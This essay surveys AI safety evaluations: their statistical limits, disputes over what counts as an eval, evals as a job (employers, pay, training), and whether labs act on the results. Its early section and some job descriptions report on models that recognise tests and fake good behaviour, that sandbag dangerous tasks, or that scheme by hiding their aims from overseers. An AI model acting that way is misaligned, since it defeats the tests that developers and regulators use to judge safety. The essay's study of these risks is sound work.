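The main weakness of safety evals is that failing to find danger doesn't prove there is none. A thorough search that finds nothing is still some evidence of safety, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find any danger that existed. Burden and colleagues' wording, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is therefore slightly too strong. If a tester made 20 attempts with the model that breaks into a server 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 54%, so finding nothing would be weak evidence of safety. With 100 attempts, that chance would fall to about 5%.

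Repeating a test helps if earlier attempts failed by chance, but not if the tester never thought of the prompt that works or an attacker has better tools. Language models can react strongly to small changes in wording, and Apollo Research concedes that any test of behaviour covers only a small part of what users might type. ARC's tests of GPT-4 had this problem. Apollo recommends using evals to reduce uncertainty but advises against relying on them alone for high-confidence claims.

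Eval awareness makes the problem worse. A model that recognizes a test might fake good behaviour, as Shevlane and colleagues warned, or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test would then only produce more misleading results. In March 2025 Apollo Research reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognized when it was in an alignment evaluation. A model can recognize a test without changing its behaviour, so the finding doesn't show that the model's good behaviour was fake. But it does weaken the inference from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour elsewhere, which alignment evaluations depend on.

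One response to the problem is to make tests more like real use. In December 2025, OpenAI published work on using "production evaluations" to sidestep it ("production" is the engineers' word for a system in actual service). The following month, Igor Ivanov, who often writes on the subject, argued on LessWrong that better evals would not be enough.

### Attempts to settle the definition

Apollo Research proposed in January 2024 that evals are "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". This covers benchmarks, product tests and safety tests, and even tests that look inside a model, which Burden and colleagues do not count as evaluation. Apollo noted that people often use the word in a safety context but did not make safety part of the definition. Requiring measurement to be "systematic" would probably exclude Barnes's informal deception eval of 2021 and the adjusting by feel that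 Shankar defended. The definition would also exclude Hubinger's understanding-based evaluations, because they test developers rather than models.

A taxonomy posted on LessWrong in August 2024 instead classifies tests by how the tester uses the result. In this scheme, an evaluation needs a standard of better or worse, such as "higher honesty is better" or a minimum score, and a test without one is only a "characterization". Measuring the average length of the assistant's replies would be a characterization until the shop decided that shorter replies were better. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because testers often don't state their standards. It also doesn't separate safety evals from the other kinds, since every benchmark with a ranking has a standard too.

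Ivanov returned to the question in December 2025 with *What is an evaluation, and why this definition matters*. Several of his later posts were about alignment evals and eval awareness, where the definition has practical consequences. If an evaluation must show how a model behaves in real use, an exercise that the model recognizes as a test may not qualify.

Some people who build products would rather drop the word. In an article for O'Reilly, a technical publisher, two practitioners write that they have "started to really hate the term". They complain that colleagues who want to "build evals" usually mean using one language model to grade another, while people who ask how a new model's evals look are asking about benchmarks. When somebody asks how many evals a team has, the two can't tell whether to count test examples or measures.

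Even people who write eval software disagree about whether an eval is one task or a collection of tasks. OpenAI defined an eval as a task and called its ten logic puzzles one eval. The programmer Simon Willison defines an eval as a collection of tasks, and under his definition each of the ten puzzles is a task. He released a testing tool in July 2026 and found that the vocabulary took more time than any other part of the project.

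## How did "evals" become the name of a job?

In her early-2023 talk, Beth Barnes said it would be good if it were "someone's job to look at models and decide if they're going to kill us". Her team at ARC was trying to take on that job, but few people had applied to join, and some people had told her they assumed ARC already had enough candidates. Barnes wanted many more people in the field, and eventually many groups testing for different dangers.

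In *Would more model evals teams be good?* (February 2023), Ryan Kidd imagines a law requiring companies to get a certificate from an approved evaluator before they train or release certain models. If evaluators compete for clients, the most lenient one might win the most business. One commenter suggested testing evaluators by slipping deliberately flawed models in among the real ones, but conceded that a convincingly dangerous model would probably be dangerous. The same commenter proposed making evaluators pay for whatever they missed, though no one could collect that payment after human extinction. Another commenter thought competition would produce better methods and couldn't see how the field would agree on a single evaluator.

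New teams appeared before anyone had solved Kidd's problem. Apollo Research announced its launch on LessWrong on 30 May 2023. By 4 August its head, Marius Hobbhahn, was advertising there for evals engineers and scientists, and Barnes posted *METR is hiring!* on 26 December. Governments began recruiting too. Britain launched what is now the AI Security Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the institute later offered engineers £85,000–£135,000 in *Research Engineer, AISI*. In November 2024 the EU's AI Office called for evaluators to join a workshop on the risks of general-purpose models.

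### Ways in

Hobbhahn did much to turn these vacancies into a field that newcomers could prepare for. Apollo published its starter guide in January 2024 and a reading list in October. A month later, in *Which evals resources would be good?*, Hobbhahn (2024) called for "a bigger evals field" that would be easy and attractive to join. The plan was largely to copy what the researcher Neel Nanda had done for interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. In March 2025 Hobbhahn posted a list of more than 100 projects and open problems.

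In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, invited funding proposals for work to improve capability evaluations. Newcomers can train through programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced AI safety researchers. The UK institute counts MATS experience in favour of applicants for its scientist jobs but doesn't require it.

Apollo Research accepts self-taught applicants and doesn't set general coding puzzles. Its *Research Scientist/Engineer* listing describes a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews that resemble the actual work, and a final interview with Hobbhahn. It recommends preparing with projects like those in the starter guide, such as building tests for AI agents in Inspect, the UK institute's free evals software. METR also uses Inspect, so a newcomer who learns it can use it at several employers.

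### A week in safety evals

According to *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals* (2025), an evals engineer there runs a testing campaign every couple of weeks on models from the major laboratories. Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) adds that these models are unreleased. The engineer tests each one in a set of scenarios, looks through transcripts of what it wrote and did, and reports anything worrying to the developer. Staff also build new tests, which may include hundreds of scenarios, and automate as much of the process as they can.

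METR's 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, describes similar work. The successful applicant will connect models to METR's agent software, run them on tasks, check the results and write them up for regulators and the public. METR wants people who read transcripts closely enough to spot bugs. Otherwise, a model that failed only because a tool was broken would look safer than it is.

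Evals staff inside a laboratory may test a model before it is finished. Anthropic's job *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* covers hundreds of evals that run on successive versions of Claude during training. The engineer has to be on call and, if scores suddenly look wrong, may have only hours to work out whether the fault is in the model, the data, the test software or the computers. These evals measure reasoning, knowledge and personality as well as safety, so the job includes a lot of ordinary benchmarking. Anthropic advertised a separate job, *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals* (2026).

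The UK's AI Security Institute has a team that studies whether the tests can still be trusted. Its job listing, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes research on eval awareness and on models whose written reasoning doesn't match what they are doing. Scientists on the team design experiments and write up the results, while engineers build the systems that run the experiments. Both may also review laboratories' own risk assessments.

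Most of these employers care more about software engineering than about knowledge of catastrophic risk. For a "Cloud Evals Infrastructure Engineer", METR (2026) required at least eight years' experience with cloud computing and listed "familiarity with the wacky world of AI safety" only as a bonus. Applicants also increasingly need to be good at using AI. The UK institute requires that they can supervise AI agents and check their work.

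Pay varies widely. METR offers $286,000–$503,000 for the evaluation job, and in 2024 it advertised $180,000–$420,000 for research engineers. Anthropic offers $320,000–$485,000 for its model evaluations job, and Apollo offers £100,000–£200,000. The UK institute's pay scale runs from £65,000 to £145,000, but the institute expects to fill its post at £85,000–£95,000, or one grade higher for an exceptional candidate. At the exchange rate in Apollo's advertisement, METR's $286,000 minimum is more than twice £95,000.

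METR has also become a more conventional employer. Its general application form, which dates from January 2023 but has later edits, describes a trial period of one to four weeks. Its *Careers* page describes a usual trial of about two days and lists benefits including matched pension contributions and a budget for coaching managers.

### Evals engineers for products

Companies that build on language models were meanwhile hiring people to run product evals. Fieldguide, which makes software for accounting firms, wants an *AI Engineer, Quality* to work only on evals. The engineer will build a system that can test any new model on all of the company's important tasks within hours of its release, and will turn failures that customers encounter into new tests. Fieldguide offers $170,000–$220,000 and looks for people who have already put language-model features into real use, but it doesn't require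 accounting experience.

Some employers use "eval" in the job title. Braintrust's *Eval Engineer* designs tests of new AI capabilities and publishes the results for software developers. This work is closer to benchmarking than to checking one product. Braintrust sells evals software, so the published results presumably also serve as advertising. In *What Is Eval Engineering?*, an article for the software company Splunk, Pratik Bhavsar calls eval engineering a discipline. Bhavsar wants evals to run continuously and stop bad answers before customers see them, though many engineers would call such a check a guardrail.

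The best-known training on this side is *AI Evals For Engineers & PMs*, a course by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. It costs $4,500 for 15 live sessions, and the next round starts on 30 January 2027. Students build an agent and apply the instructors' method for product evals to it. They also learn some red-teaming, probing the agent for unsafe behaviour. Husain now works on applied evals at OpenAI.

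Product managers take the course because somebody has to decide what a good answer is, and engineers often can't decide this alone. Maven, which sells the course, lists "AI Evals" as a separate subject in its product catalogue, alongside user research and prototyping. This shows that people will pay to learn the skill, but not how many employers require it. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar advise against trying to sell colleagues on "evals". They suggest reading 50 to 100 real conversations and showing the team the most common failures.

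### Two advertisements compared

Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers and other businesses, has advertised for an "Evals Engineer, Applied AI". Apollo used the title "Evals Engineer" in its 2025 hiring post, but the job in Apollo's 2026 advertisement is very different from Scale AI's.

| | Apollo Research | Scale AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee tests | The most capable models, often before release | AI agents that businesses use |
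| What the employee looks for | Scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it | Work that falls short of the customer's standard |
| Where the standard comes from | Research on how a scheming model might behave | Scoring guides and examples that experts and customers help to write |
| Typical work | Designing scenarios, reading transcripts, reporting to AI developers | Building models that grade other models, analysing customers' feedback |
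| Background | Strong Python; no formal background needed | A degree or equivalent experience, and at least two years in machine learning |
| Pay | £100,000–£200,000 (about $135,000–$270,000) | $179,400–$224,250 |

Both employers want somebody who can write Python and find patterns in large amounts of model output, so an engineer could plausibly move from one job to the other. The jobs differ mainly in what happens after a bad result. At Scale AI the customer's agent needs more work, whereas at Apollo a developer may have to reconsider releasing a model. Applicants can't tell this difference from the job title or the employer's name. OpenAI, for example, has advertised for researchers to join its Preparedness team, which deals with catastrophic risks, and design evals around realistic threats, but its evals jobs also include work on making models more capable.

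### Does the work speed up AI?

In her talk, Barnes worried that if evaluators show that a model can run a scam, a start-up may try to turn that ability into a product, or criminals may copy the method. People may also try to raise a score that explicitly measures something bad. She answered that ARC should do little to improve models compared with what the laboratories and the public were already doing. ARC would keep its techniques private by default, and a board of less invested people would check its reasoning.

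Paul Christiano, who ran ARC, was encouraging the team to publish more. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that such information makes society much better at handling the risks, though he acknowledged that this was controversial among effective altruists. The two positions are compatible if evaluators publish what a model can do but not how they got it to do it. However, outsiders then can't check the result properly.

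Neither reply works well for evals jobs whose purpose is to improve models. The researcher hired through OpenAI's listing *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* joins the team that trains the company's agents, and the job pays $205,000–$380,000. An environment here is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores it. Developers can use the score to measure the model or as a reward in training, so a good test can also be used to teach the ability it measures. An earlier version of the listing, *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* (2026), described a separate team that guided decisions about training, safety and launches. OpenAI says the aim is safe AI, but somebody who wants to avoid speeding up AI should probably not take the current job.

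### Does anyone use the results?

In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, posted *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* on LessWrong. His complaint is somewhat less true now. Apollo says it tests models from several laboratories every couple of weeks, and METR says it spent three months of 2026 on an industry-wide risk assessment. But evaluators who test often may still have poor access to the models, as ARC did with GPT-4, and a company can release a model whatever they find.

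In June 2025 Stein-Perlman criticized the companies' own tests in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. If a company concludes that its model is safe because it scored low on a dangerous task, the company has to show that its testers tried hard enough to get a high score. This criticism is partly a source of work for people considering a career in evals. The UK institute's scientists review such claims before release, and it wants applicants who can "poke holes in safety claims".

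In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2024) doubted that many evals were worth building. He wanted an eval to be scientifically rigorous, track progress over a wide range of ability, measure something clearly worrying and prompt a useful response, and he thought many proposals failed on all four counts. A test with a single pass mark, for instance, is informative only around the time that models reach it. This criticism applies to ARC's replication threshold but much less to METR's later "time horizon", which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human. However, METR says the time horizon measure is close to saturation and is building a replacement.

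Ngo and METR disagreed more directly about testing whether AI can automate machine-learning research. Ngo thought such tests would worry only people who already believed in catastrophic risk. METR recruited people to build them in *METR is hiring ML research engineers and scientists*, arguing that a system that can improve itself might gain dangerous abilities faster than anyone could respond. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't show that the results would persuade skeptics.

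Ngo also warned that evals are unusually easy to start on, which can hide how hard it is to make a good one. As in other sciences, a few evals would probably matter far more than the rest. Hobbhahn's guides make starting even easier, so they may lead to many more weak evals than strong ones. That isn't necessarily a reason to keep people out, and Ngo still favoured funding talented people to work on evals.

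### Outside auditors

Demand for outside evaluators may soon rise sharply. The White House said in December 2026 that six AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors. Auditors do more than run evals, so the number of new evals jobs is hard to predict.

Evaluators may struggle to keep up. METR said in its 2026 advertisement that its evaluations were not yet fast, reliable or numerous enough for a formal role in regulation, and that it was hiring partly to change this. Kidd's worry about lenient evaluators also becomes a practical problem if the companies can choose their own auditors.
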